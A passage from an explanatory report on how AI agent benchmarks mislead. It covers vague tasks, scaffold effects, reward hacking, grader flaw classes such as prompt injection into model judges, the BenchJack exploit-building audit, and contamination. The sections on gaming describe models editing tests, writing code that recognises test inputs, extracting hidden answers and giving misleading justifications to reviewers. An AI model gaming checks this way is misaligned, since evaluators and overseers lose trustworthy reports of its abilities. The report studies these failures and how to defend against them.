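Tasks can also be too hard for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Cuadron and colleagues judged the instructions too vague in 31 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks and 53 of its 115 retail tasks. In some, the customer wants to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the benchmark accepts only one of them. They estimate that errors in the original tasks limited scores to about 70 percent on the airline tasks and 92 percent on the retail tasks. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's benchmark page for the original airline set lists known faults in 24 of the 50 tasks, and the leaderboard's cleaned version keeps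 the other 26.

Cuadron and colleagues tested three models on the original and repaired airline tasks, averaging three runs. They also tested each model with SABER, their addition to the scaffold. SABER repeats the relevant rules before the agent changes anything in the database, and asks the simulated customer to confirm the change.

| Model | Original tasks | Original, with SABER | Repaired tasks | Repaired, with SABER |
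|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 62.6% | 78.9% | 82.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 56.0% | 72.1% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 63.3% | 58.5% | 78.2% |

Without SABER, GPT-5 scored lowest on the original tasks and highest on the repaired ones. Scores on the original tasks differ by only a few points, which could be chance with 50 tasks, but GPT-5's 34-point gain is far too large to be chance.

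Some of the gain may come from making the tasks easier as well as fairer, because the team also added detail to the customers' instructions. Real customers are often vague, and an agent that asks "which card?" shows a useful skill. But asking helps only if the simulated customer's instructions specify the card. Otherwise, even a careful agent can pass only by luck.

WebVoyager has similar problems. One task tells the agent to "book" a hotel when the aim is only to find one, so an agent that stops before payment might pass with one reviewer and fail with another. More than 75 tasks contain fixed dates, many of which have passed. Evaluators update them by different rules, and a later date can require more clicks through a calendar. Tasks can also vary with the evaluator's location, since European visitors may see cookie banners that American visitors don't.

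An agent can also fail because of its environment or scaffold. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search agents' logs for obstacles such as crashed browsers, unavailable files and missing code libraries. On three benchmarks, at least one such obstacle appeared in about 40 percent of failed runs. Some of those agents would have failed anyway, so the obstacles didn't cause all of these failures.

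Agents on AssistantBench received conflicting instructions. The benchmark's instructions were to return a blank answer if they couldn't find the information, but the scaffold's were to return an answer anyway and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models returned an explanation of why they had no answer, which counted as wrong. The benchmark also instructed agents not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes withheld an answer even when it had found the information needed to answer correctly.

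Budgets can end a run before a capable agent has finished, but their effect on scores is hard to predict. In 21 of 36 comparisons by Kapoor and colleagues, giving a model more reasoning effort left its accuracy the same or lower. Results from small benchmarks are also noisy. Inspect Evals, a public collection of benchmark code, reports 58.0 percent for GPT-5 on τ²-bench's airline tasks, with one try per task and no limit on messages. The official leaderboard reports 62.5 percent, with four tries and a limit of 100 messages. The standard error of the first figure is 7.1 points, so the comparison doesn't show whether the limit matters. To find out, evaluators would need to run the same agent several times at each of several limits and report the score at each one.

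Cost also affects which tests are run. Kapoor and colleagues did not test Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of live websites, because they expected the run to cost about $20,000.

### How much the scaffold contributes

To measure a scaffold's effect, evaluators must keep the model and tasks fixed. This was rare before Kapoor and colleagues started their leaderboard. Only two of its nine benchmarks already had results for at least four of the models with the same scaffold. The team then ran 21,730 attempts for about $40,000.

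Twelve model configurations were run on two benchmarks, once with a general-purpose scaffold and once with a scaffold built for the benchmark. The specialised scaffold scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of research papers, and in 11 of 12 on a small subset of SWE-bench Verified. If each comparison were a coin toss, 9 or more wins would happen about 7 percent of the time, and 11 or more about 0.3 percent of the time. These odds are only a rough guide because the comparisons share the same tasks, but the SWE-bench result is clearly stronger. The general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

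The best scaffold also depended on the model. On Online Mind2Web, Claude models did better with the Browser-Use scaffold, while OpenAI models did better with SeeAct, which works from screenshots. An evaluator who used only one of these scaffolds would have favoured one company's models, even though every model got the same software.

The size of the effect varies a lot. Zhang and colleagues cite a result from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of specialist computer work, in which switching between competitive scaffolds changed the pass rate by 4.9 to 7.2 points, about a third of the spread between models. SABER had a larger effect on some models. On the repaired airline tasks, it reduced the gap between the best and worst of the three models from 20.4 points to 3.8. A customer who saw only the results with SABER might reasonably choose the cheapest model.

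SABER's request for confirmation gives the simulated customer an extra chance to correct a mistake, so its gains don't come only from better use of the same information. The extra chance might explain why GPT-5 gained 17 points on the original tasks, which had vague instructions, but only 3 on the repaired ones. Qwen gained more on the repaired tasks, so this can't be the whole explanation.

### Is the scaffold part of what the benchmark measures?

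In a hypothetical case, a model attempts interactive puzzles whose rules it has to discover by acting. It scores 60 percent with a scaffold that works the same way for every company's models, and 90 percent with one its provider designed. The provider's scaffold is better at choosing which earlier material to keep in the text the model sees. The model and the puzzles are the same in both tests, so the 30-point gap comes from the scaffold.

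One reading is that the provider's scaffold distorts the measurement of the model. If the aim is to compare models from different companies, they should all have the same help, so 60 percent is the figure to use. The 90 percent figure doesn't show how far ahead the model is, because other models might also improve with scaffolds designed for them.

On the other reading, the scaffold is part of the system. No language model can play an interactive puzzle without software that passes on its moves and keeps some record of earlier ones. If customers use the model with its provider's software, testing it without that software means testing a product nobody would choose. A common scaffold isn't neutral either, as the results for Browser-Use and SeeAct show. On this reading, 60 percent understates what the system can do.

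The score with the shared scaffold is better evidence of how models compare under one set of conditions, while the score with the provider's scaffold is better evidence of what the full system can achieve on these puzzles. Neither measures what the model can do "by itself", because even that test would require choosing a minimal scaffold. Evaluators who want to rank models more generally should test each one with several scaffolds. If the order changes, as it did on Online Mind2Web, they can't report a single ranking because it depends on the scaffold.

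Treating the scaffold as part of the system doesn't justify everything a developer might put in it. A memory feature that works on unfamiliar tasks is part of a general system, but a prompt that explains the rules of particular puzzles replaces the ability the benchmark is meant to test. Cases that are harder to classify, such as a planning routine that developers adjusted over many runs on the same kind of puzzle, need a test on puzzles the developers haven't seen.

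### What a benchmark's name covers

Even if the tasks, budget and scaffold are all sound, the score can depend on which tasks the developer happened to include. "Web use" could cover searching, shopping, filling in forms, managing an account and more. Akkil and colleagues point out that mock websites often lack features common on real ones, such as complicated date pickers, pages that keep loading as the user scrolls, and content embedded from other sites. An agent could do well on a mock shop without encountering any of these.

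A score also depends on the benchmark's mix of websites. Akkil and colleagues revised WebVoyager and measured a success rate of 68.6 percent for OpenAI's web agent Operator, compared with the 87 percent OpenAI had reported on WebVoyager. The revision removed easy tasks, required agents to stay on the named website and changed the success criteria, so the gap has several possible causes. Most of the researchers work for Emergence AI, which builds its own web agent. Operator's range across websites is more informative than its average, running from 100 percent on Apple's website to 35 percent on Booking.com. A benchmark with 70 percent of its tasks on Apple's site and 30 percent on Booking.com would give Operator a score of 80.5 percent. Reversing the proportions would lower the score to 54.5 percent without any change in the agent.

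"Software engineering" is just as broad. SWE-bench Verified tests only repairs to existing projects, so it leaves out designing a new system, reviewing a colleague's code, and finding out what a client wants. The Terminal-Bench team, whose benchmark tests tasks done on a computer's command line, acknowledged a similar gap. For version 3.0, they added longer tasks, more kinds of work outside coding, and environments with several connected machines.

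The way developers write tasks can narrow what a benchmark tests without anyone noticing. In τ²-bench and similar benchmarks, developers usually imagine a customer's request first and then work out which tools it requires. Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) argue that this captures only a small part of the ways agents use tools, because some combinations never occur to the writers. Their method, TASTE, starts with a combination of tools and then creates a task that requires it.

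Narrower names would make these limits easier to see. τ-bench's airline score could be called "changing bookings by text chat under a written policy". That name is clumsy, but it makes clear that the score doesn't cover phone calls or searching through company documents. Voice agents did worse in Sierra's later tests, completing 31 to 51 percent of tasks with clean audio and 26 to 38 percent with realistic noise and interruptions, compared with about 54 percent for text agents without extended reasoning.

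Sub-scores can also show why agents fail. In Sierra's banking tasks, agents have to find the relevant rules among 698 documents and then act on them. The best model at launch, GPT-5.2, completed about 25 percent of the tasks. When Sierra gave models exactly the documents they needed, performance rose only to 40 percent, so better search alone would leave most of the tasks unsolved.

Sub-scores are less precise than an overall average because each one rests on fewer tasks. Akkil and colleagues used 35 tasks for most websites, so the 95 percent confidence interval for Operator's score of 35 percent on Booking.com runs from about 21 to 51 percent. That interval is narrow enough to separate Booking.com from Apple's website, but too wide to rank two agents that differ by ten points on either site. Reporting ten abilities separately therefore requires many more tasks than reporting a single average.

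## How do agents game the scoring, and what reduces it?

Agents sometimes raise their scores by altering tests, copying leaked answers or writing code that recognises the test cases. Reviewers found attempts at such cheating in 1.3 percent of runs on a benchmark built to resist it. GPT-5 cheated 76 percent of the time on a set of coding tasks that can only be passed by cheating. Developers can close many loopholes by keeping the grader and the answers out of the agent's reach, but they can't show that none remain.

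### Hacking, cheating and unexpected solutions

If the mock shop's grading script sits in a folder that the agent can write to, the agent can edit the script to record a pass. This is reward hacking, because it raises the agent's score without changing the address. If the developer puts the expected answers into the scaffold before the run, the developer is cheating, though the model may do nothing wrong. An agent that changes the address by asking the support chat is neither reward hacking nor cheating, because the parcel still goes to the right place, although the benchmark's writers may not have thought of that route.

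METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and counted a model as cheating when it improved its result by exploiting bugs in the environment or using strategies the task disallowed. This definition doesn't require proof of intent, but it works best when the instructions are clear. For example, changing the address through the shop's programming interface is cheating if the task says to use only the website, but not if the task leaves the method open.

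### What an attacker can exploit

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) treated benchmarks as a security problem. They reviewed reported cases of reward hacking and sorted the underlying flaws into eight classes.

| Flaw | What is wrong | Example in the mock shop |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | Agent and grader share an environment | The agent can edit the grading script |
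| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution | A file of expected addresses is on the agent's computer |
| Code execution in the grader | The grader runs text or code that the agent supplies | The grader treats the agent's reply as a program |
| Injection into a model judge | The judge can mistake the agent's text for instructions | The reply tells the judge to record a pass |
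| Weak string matching | Certain words are enough to pass | A reply that lists every address passes |
| Gaps in the grading logic | The check doesn't test what it should | A crash in the grader doesn't count as a fail |
| Trust in untrusted output | The grader accepts a result that the agent could have written | The grader reads the verdict from a log the agent can edit |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers the task doesn't need | The agent has administrator access to the server |

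Some of these flaws also cause accidental false passes, as weak string matching did on WebArena. One flaw can also make others easier to exploit, as administrator access does, even though it may do no harm by itself. Wang and colleagues turned the classes of flaws into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for developers, including whether the grading code runs outside the agent's environment and whether an agent that returns empty responses scores above zero on any task.

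They also built BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent (Claude Code in their experiments) to audit a benchmark in three stages. In reconnaissance, the agent reads the benchmark's code, finds the scoring functions and task files, and maps where a tested agent's output reaches the grader. In the flaw scan, it checks for the eight classes of flaw, using conventional code-checking tools to help find known dangerous patterns, and records each flaw's location, severity and affected tasks. In exploit construction, it writes an attack, runs it against the benchmark and revises it to pass as many tasks as possible without solving them.

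An exploit counts only if it runs through the benchmark's official entry point with a default or minimal agent, and uses only information and actions available to a model during the evaluation. This rule excludes scaffolds that tamper with the benchmark beforehand, since that would be cheating by the developer. One attack on WebArena seems hard to reconcile with the rule, because a stand-in model answers both the agent's calls and the judge's, and a model under test can't normally choose its own judge. But WebArena also had leaked answers and weak string matching, so the finding that agents can exploit it doesn't depend on this attack.

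BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench, OSWorld and WebArena. Its exploits achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. On the tenth, AgentBench, which combines different kinds of tasks, the exploit worked on all the database tasks but not on all the others. Most flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. Isolation failures were less common than some other flaws, but one was often enough to compromise the whole benchmark. For example, SWE-bench Verified runs the tests in the same environment as the agent's patch and accepts the results reported there, so a nine-line file could make nearly every task pass.

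These results show what an attacker can exploit, but not how often models do it. BenchJack's agent was given the benchmark's code and told to find exploits, while an agent under test has a task to complete and often can't read the grader. The same flaw could therefore inflate one model's score by many points and leave another's unchanged.

### How often agents exploit it

Evaluators have seen models reward hack without being told to. According to Wang and colleagues, METR observed reward hacking in more than 30 percent of evaluation runs with the 2025 models o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR later detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. On one task, Sol put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the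 expected answer. R&D World reports that OpenAI's documentation for the model also acknowledges cases of cheating.

A leaderboard score can include such passes before anyone notices. The developer IQuestLab first reported 81.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified for its open coding model, IQuest-Coder-V1. Wang and colleagues report that the model got about a quarter of its correct answers by searching the project's version history and copying the official fix. AiCybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, a review on a small technical blog, attributes this to IQuestLab's use of outdated copies of the environment that still contained later changes to the projects. The review adds that IQuestLab reran the model in the official environment and published a corrected score of 76.2 percent, which the *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026) also gives.

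The score fell by only 5.2 points, less than the amount of copying would suggest. A quarter of 81.4 percent is about 20 points, so the score would have fallen to about 61 percent if the model had failed all those tasks in the second run. The model could probably solve many of them without help, or had looked at the history without needing it. Chance differences between the runs may also have contributed.

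A pass that depends on finding the fix in the project's history is poor evidence of skill at fixing bugs, because a real project's history can't contain a fix that nobody has written yet. None of this shows that IQuestLab meant to deceive anyone, and the model may not have broken an explicit rule, since programmers read project histories all the time.

Members of the SWE-bench team wrote on Hacker News that the exposed history was a bug, since patched, and that it seemed to affect only more recent models. Superconductor, a company with its own coding benchmark, found little copying from the repository until it tested Grok 4.5, when 20 of 30 solutions showed evidence of cheating. The sample is small and comes from the company's own audit, but both accounts suggest that a flaw can go unnoticed until newer models start using it.

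To count hacks in ordinary runs, someone has to decide which passes were honest. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) largely avoids this problem by using tasks with no honest solution. The researchers had a language model change the tests for coding problems from SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench so that they contradicted the task descriptions. In the "one-off" version, a test might require a function to return 5 when the description implies 4. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require both 4 and 5 for the same input. For SWE-bench, the researchers removed any altered task that either the official fix or an empty patch could pass. Each version has 349 SWE-bench tasks and 103 LiveCodeBench tasks.

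Agents had instructions not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a flawed one. GPT-5 still passed 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9 percent of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that detected particular test inputs, returned different answers on repeated calls, or redefined equality so that a comparison always succeeded. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods.

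The rates are high partly because agents had no other way to pass. On an ordinary task, an agent that can find an honest solution may have no reason to cheat. Some passes may also not have been deliberate cheating. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, agents still passed a few tasks, mostly with solutions that seemed broad enough to handle unexpected cases.

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) reports far fewer attempts to game the scoring on a benchmark designed to resist them. The benchmark has 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database, with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. Fourteen models ran each task eight times, 2,912 runs in total. Language models reviewed every run, and people checked each finding that counted.

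Cole and colleagues counted an exploit attempt only if the agent carried out an action and its commands made clear that the purpose was to raise the score without doing the intended engineering. The agent's stated reasoning could support a finding but wasn't required, because the amount of visible reasoning varies widely between models. Attempts that failed or that the agent later reversed also counted.

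By this rule, 38 runs (1.3 percent) contained an attempt. The reviewers left out 11 borderline cases, such as an agent briefly editing a local build script. Including them would raise the rate to about 1.7 percent if each was a separate run. Ten of the 38 runs copied shapes from worked examples on a task that asked for a program to convert unfamiliar drawings. The researchers call these the least clear-cut attempts, and excluding them would lower the rate to 1.0 percent.

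The rate also varied between models. Gemini 4 Argon had the highest at 5.3 percent (11 of 208 runs), but seven of those 11 were on one task. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had no counted attempts, but a model with a true rate of 1.4 percent would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of having none in 208 runs, even if the reviewers missed nothing and the runs were independent.

### Scoring a run that cheated

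After detecting a cheating run, evaluators still have to decide how to score it. METR faced this decision when it estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50 percent time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes half the time.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
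| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that this puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. It also puts Sol below Claude Mythos Preview, which METR had estimated at 16 hours or more. Under either of the other ways of treating cheating, Sol's estimate would be far above 16 hours.

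An agent's score can depend on how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks, passes three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure, 50 percent if the evaluator drops those runs, and 70 percent if cheating counts as success.

Counting cheating as failure is reasonable for a customer who wants to know how often the agent finishes the work within the rules. But it may understate ability, because some agents that cheat could have completed the task honestly. IQuest-Coder's small drop in the second run suggests that this can happen often. Counting cheating as success measures how well the agent can satisfy this particular grader by any means.

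Excluding the cheating runs assumes that the remaining tasks are representative. It also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, when the suite already had few long ones. According to The Decoder, only five of its 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or longer. This lack of data helps explain an upper limit of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. Closing the loopholes and rerunning the affected tasks, as IQuestLab did, would be more informative. If that isn't possible, evaluators can report the results under all three treatments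 and the number of runs involved.

### Limiting access and opportunity

Separating the agent from the grader makes tampering much harder. In OWE-Bench, a separate computer with no internet access collects only the files the agent is supposed to submit and grades them with its own clean copy of the checking code. One model altered the program that collected its changes to hide edits elsewhere, but nothing it changed reached the grader. No attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score in any of the 2,912 runs.

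Isolation is less effective against exploits of the task itself. Six of the OWE-Bench runs that returned copied shapes earned some reward, because the grader correctly measured shapes that happened to be partly right. Cole and colleagues set these scores to zero, and did the same for two runs in which agents had kept data outside the permitted workspace. No model's average fell by more than 0.13 points, and the rankings did not change.

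The grader in a code benchmark usually has to run the agent's program. If that program can alter the test results, grading on a separate computer doesn't solve the problem, because the program runs there too. The score has to come from a process that the submitted code can't change.

Hidden tests prevent agents from fitting their code to known checks. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but performance on the original tasks also declined. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored that performance. Read-only access worked particularly well for Claude Opus 4.1, which mainly cheated by editing tests, but it can't stop an agent from writing code that recognises the tests. In OWE-Bench, Gemini 4 Argon wrote shortcuts specifically for publicly available test programs in seven runs, and all seven failed hidden checks.

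Hidden cases also expose weaknesses unrelated to cheating. Final solutions scored 18 points higher on the cases provided to agents than on the hidden ones, across the 21 OWE-Bench tasks where the researchers could compare the two. Exploit attempts were far too rare to explain most of that gap. An agent can honestly test its work on the cases it has and still miss conditions they don't cover.

Another defence, least privilege, gives agents only the access that a task requires. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes running the benchmark without network access and removing all project history from after the original bug report. This blocks the method IQuest-Coder used. But some tasks need web search, and blocking the internet would change what they measure. OWE-Bench instead lets agents search a stored copy of the web from before its tasks were public, and searches for the benchmark's solutions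 found nothing.

Instructions can reduce cheating too. Zhong and colleagues compared a looser prompt with one that told agents to stop and report flawed tests. In a separate experiment, they let agents end the run by asking for human help. The table shows the effect of each change on the conflicting tasks.

| Change | Tasks | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter prompt | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
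| Stricter prompt | LiveCodeBench | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| Stricter prompt | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter prompt | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to ask for help | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to ask for help | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The option to ask for help reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1, so evaluators can't assume that a remedy tested on one model will work on another. Allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80 to 83 percent, but also raised cheating on the conflicting tasks from 33 to 38 percent. Better instructions don't remove the loophole, so an agent that ignores them can still use it.

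Reviewing runs can catch hacks that get past these defences, but automated reviewers miss many. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, model reviewers caught 86 to 89 percent of cheating on the altered LiveCodeBench tasks. On SWE-bench, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42 to 50 percent and Claude Opus 4 caught 57 to 65 percent. In one missed case, an agent was supposed to replace outdated database settings, but the altered test required the old setting to take priority. The agent wrote code to match the test and described this as "backward compatibility", and the reviewer accepted the explanation.

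Missed cases also lower estimates of how common cheating is. The human checks in OWE-Bench removed false alarms, but they couldn't recover cheating attempts that the language models had missed. If the models flagged only half of these attempts, the true rate would be about 2.6 percent.

### Repeated attack and repair

Wang and colleagues also used BenchJack to test repairs. After each successful attack, another coding agent patched the benchmark, and BenchJack looked for new exploits. One round of patches blocked almost all the original exploits. But when BenchJack attacked again, the hackable share was less than half its original size on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable. Patches were easy to bypass when the agent and grader shared an environment, and fixing that would require a redesign.

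BenchJack had less success against AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro than against the other benchmarks. After three rounds of attack and repair, it could hack fewer than 10 percent of the tasks on each of the four, and none on WebArena or OSWorld.

A hackable share of zero means only that this attacker found no working exploit. An earlier audit by a Berkeley team reached 73 percent on OSWorld (Buntz, 2026, *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*), but BenchJack later exceeded 90 percent on the unpatched benchmark. A stronger agent might find a way past the repairs. BenchJack's eight classes of flaw also come from past incidents, so it could miss a new kind.

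Even after a benchmark is repaired, finding out whether agents gamed it to get their earlier scores requires reviewing or repeating the old runs. A low share of hackable tasks also doesn't show that the repaired grader is accurate, since a grader that rejected every submission, including correct ones, would be impossible to hack.

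## What goes wrong when agents are developed against a fixed suite?

When a benchmark's tasks stay the same, developers can fit their agents to those tasks, and scores can rise faster than ability. Blocking web pages that leak answers lowered the scores of five search agents by 0.1 to 5.1 points. Picking the best of twenty equally good scaffolds can add about nine points by luck alone.

In the mock shop, a score could be inflated because the model saw the tasks and answers in training, or because the agent found the answers on the web during a run. The developer may also have adjusted the scaffold until the agent passed these tasks, or trained the model in a copy of the shop with different customers and orders. Training in a copy is the hardest case to judge, because it can inflate the score while also teaching the agent to manage orders.

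### Tasks seen in training

In its 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI found many faulty tests and also looked for signs that models had seen the tasks before. The first sign was that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly mention. The model's reasoning included the memorized detail that Django added this parameter around version 4.1.

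OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the task's ID, description, official fix and tests, and could vary its prompts over 15 turns. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new detail about the task the answer contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much, and people reviewed the examples OpenAI published.

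All three models reproduced details of some tasks. Given only a task ID, Gemini recited parts of the description and the fix for a bug in Django's username checks. Claude quoted a comment from the changed code word for word. GPT-5.2 wrote the fix for a login bug after a hint that Django shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. The hint contains half of the fix, but the model also added the official fix's check for a missing password.

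These examples are good evidence that the models had seen the material, but they don't show how much this raised their scores. OpenAI didn't say how many tasks were affected. The models may have learned the fixes from Django's own code and release notes rather than from a copy of the benchmark. Knowing Django well is useful in programming, but a model fixing a new bug can't rely on remembering the fix.

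On SWE-bench Pro, the same method found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete fix. Even so, frontier models' pass rate on its public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent within eight months, according to a later OpenAI post. Better models, exposure to the tasks and tuning could all have contributed. Results on SWE-bench Pro's tasks from private repositories would help separate these explanations.

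A model can also know an answer without having seen the question. BrowseComp is a set of hard questions meant to require long web searches. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.5 answered up to 28 percent of them without searching. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) found that another model, given four attempts per question, got 44.5 percent right at least once.

*LiveBrowseComp* also tested six models with a working search tool after removing every document that supported the correct answer. The models answered 6.2 percent of the questions on average, compared with 26.1 percent when they had no search tool. In a related analysis, more than half of the agents' queries came from their own guesses rather than from anything they had retrieved. The paper concludes that agents often use search to confirm answers they already have. Some of the remaining documents were chosen to be misleading,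 which may explain part of the drop. Either way, a BrowseComp score reflects both prior knowledge and search skill, so it is a poor guide for a customer who needs answers about last week's events.

### Answers found during a run

Agents with web access can find benchmark answers that were never in their training data. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, checked the logs of three Perplexity search agents for pages from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. The agents retrieved a copy of the test item for about 3.4 percent of the 2,500 expert questions in Humanity's Last Exam. One agent compared a retrieved answer with its own and submitted the retrieved one.

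Blocking Hugging Face lowered accuracy on the affected questions by about 15 percent. Even if that means 15 percentage points, the score on the whole exam would fall by only about half a point. Claude, Gemini and OpenAI agents almost never retrieved Hugging Face pages, possibly because their tools couldn't read the site's previews. The amount of leakage therefore also depends on the search tool.

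The effect of leaks on the overall score is the share of runs with a leak multiplied by how much the leak raises accuracy in those runs. Pang and colleagues measured both on BrowseComp-type questions. They flagged runs that tried to reach benchmark material, had a language model check whether the retrieved text matched the question, and then retested the agents with such pages blocked.

| Agent | Runs with a leak | Accuracy on those runs | The same, with pages blocked | Overall score | Overall, with pages blocked |
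|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% | 51.9% | 71.3% | 70.8% |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% | 75.4% | 70.2% | 69.6% |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% | 62.2% | 68.6% | 65.9% |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% | 76.2% | 64.2% | 64.1% |
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% | 46.5% | 63.4% | 58.3% |

The order of the five agents stayed the same. However, the researchers' own agent, Glasseeker-9B, scored 61.6 percent with the pages blocked, so it leads Agents-A1 only if leaks don't count.

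Leaks are more common on medical exams, whose questions circulate on study sites and forums. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, distinguished search results that point to benchmark files, pages that contain the question, and pages that contain both the question and the answer. Only pages with the answer consistently helped agents. On MedMCQA, an older exam set, the agent Tongyi DeepResearch found pages with the answers to 507 of 2,089 questions. It got 95 percent of these questions right, and 85 percent of the rest. If the two groups were equally hard, the leaks raised its overall score by about 2.4 points.

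Wang and colleagues estimate that leakage inflated scores by up to 4 percent, with the largest effect on biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This matches the gap between the agent's accuracy on all of those questions (24.8 percent) and its accuracy on the ones with no sign of leakage (20.8 percent). But the agent found explicit answers to only 3 of the 149 questions. Unless the detector missed some, copied answers can explain at most 2 of the 4 points, and the rest may be due to differences in question difficulty.

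A high leakage rate doesn't necessarily raise scores much, either. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another medical exam set. It scored 99 percent with web search and 97 percent without, so the leaks could not have raised its score much.

### Scaffolds tuned on the test tasks

A developer can also write knowledge of the tasks directly into the scaffold. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) consider this a more serious problem than training contamination. Many agent benchmarks have only a few hundred tasks, so a table of stored answers could in principle score 100 percent.

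Their main example is STeP, which led the WebArena leaderboard at the time with a score of 35.8 percent, over 10 points ahead of the next agent. STeP's scaffold contained policies written for WebArena's own tasks. For instance, several tasks on the mock version of Reddit involve opening a user's profile, and STeP's policy for this was to add `/user/` and the user's name to the site's address. This policy would stop working if the site changed its address format.

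These small risks add up because an agent may call such policies dozens of times in one task. If each call has a 1 percent chance of failing after a redesign, an agent that makes 30 calls fails about 26 percent of the time.

STeP's developers wanted to build reusable policies for a known set of tasks. The design suits that purpose, and Kapoor and colleagues don't accuse them of cheating. But a customer would be misled by reading 35.8 percent as the success rate to expect on other websites. Kapoor and colleagues expect STeP to do much worse on unfamiliar sites, where none of its policies would apply, but they didn't test this.

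### Why the best score is usually too high

Scores can rise even if nobody writes task knowledge into the scaffold. Suppose a developer tries twenty scaffolds, each with a true success rate of 50 percent, and runs each on 100 tasks with independent outcomes. The standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. The highest of twenty normally distributed scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean. The highest score is therefore about 59 percent on average, 9 points above the true rate, and there is a 44 percent chance that at least one scaffold reaches 60 percent.

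If the developer runs the winning scaffold on 100 new tasks, its expected score is 50 percent. The drop would look like overfitting, although the scaffold has not changed and nobody adapted it to the first tasks.

The table shows how the expected excess changes with the number of scaffolds and tasks, again with a true rate of 50 percent.

| Scaffolds tried | Excess with 100 tasks | Excess with 500 tasks |
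|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8 points | 2.6 points |
| 20 | 9.3 points | 4.2 points |
| 100 | 12.5 points | 5.6 points |

Results on real tasks are less random than coin tosses, which makes the effect smaller. Suppose every scaffold always passes 40 of the 100 tasks, always fails another 40, and has an even chance of passing each of the remaining 20. The standard error of a score is then 2.2 points, and the best score among twenty scaffolds is about 4 points too high.

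If some scaffolds really are better, choosing the top scorer is still sensible, but its score is inflated. For example, if true success rates vary between scaffolds with a standard deviation of 5 points, and chance adds the same amount of variation, the top scorer of twenty will be about 13 points above average, but only about half of that lead will come from a higher true success rate.

Published results fit this pattern. When Kapoor and colleagues tried to reproduce results on WebArena and the coding benchmark HumanEval, many reported scores were higher than the best of five reruns. A score from one ordinary run should be higher than all five only about one time in six. Some reported scores for baselines, the simpler agents that developers compare their own with, were lower than the worst of the five. Developers may have published their best runs, but Kapoor and colleagues also found bugs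 and differences in how people ran the evaluations, which could also explain the gaps.

### Training in a copy of the benchmark

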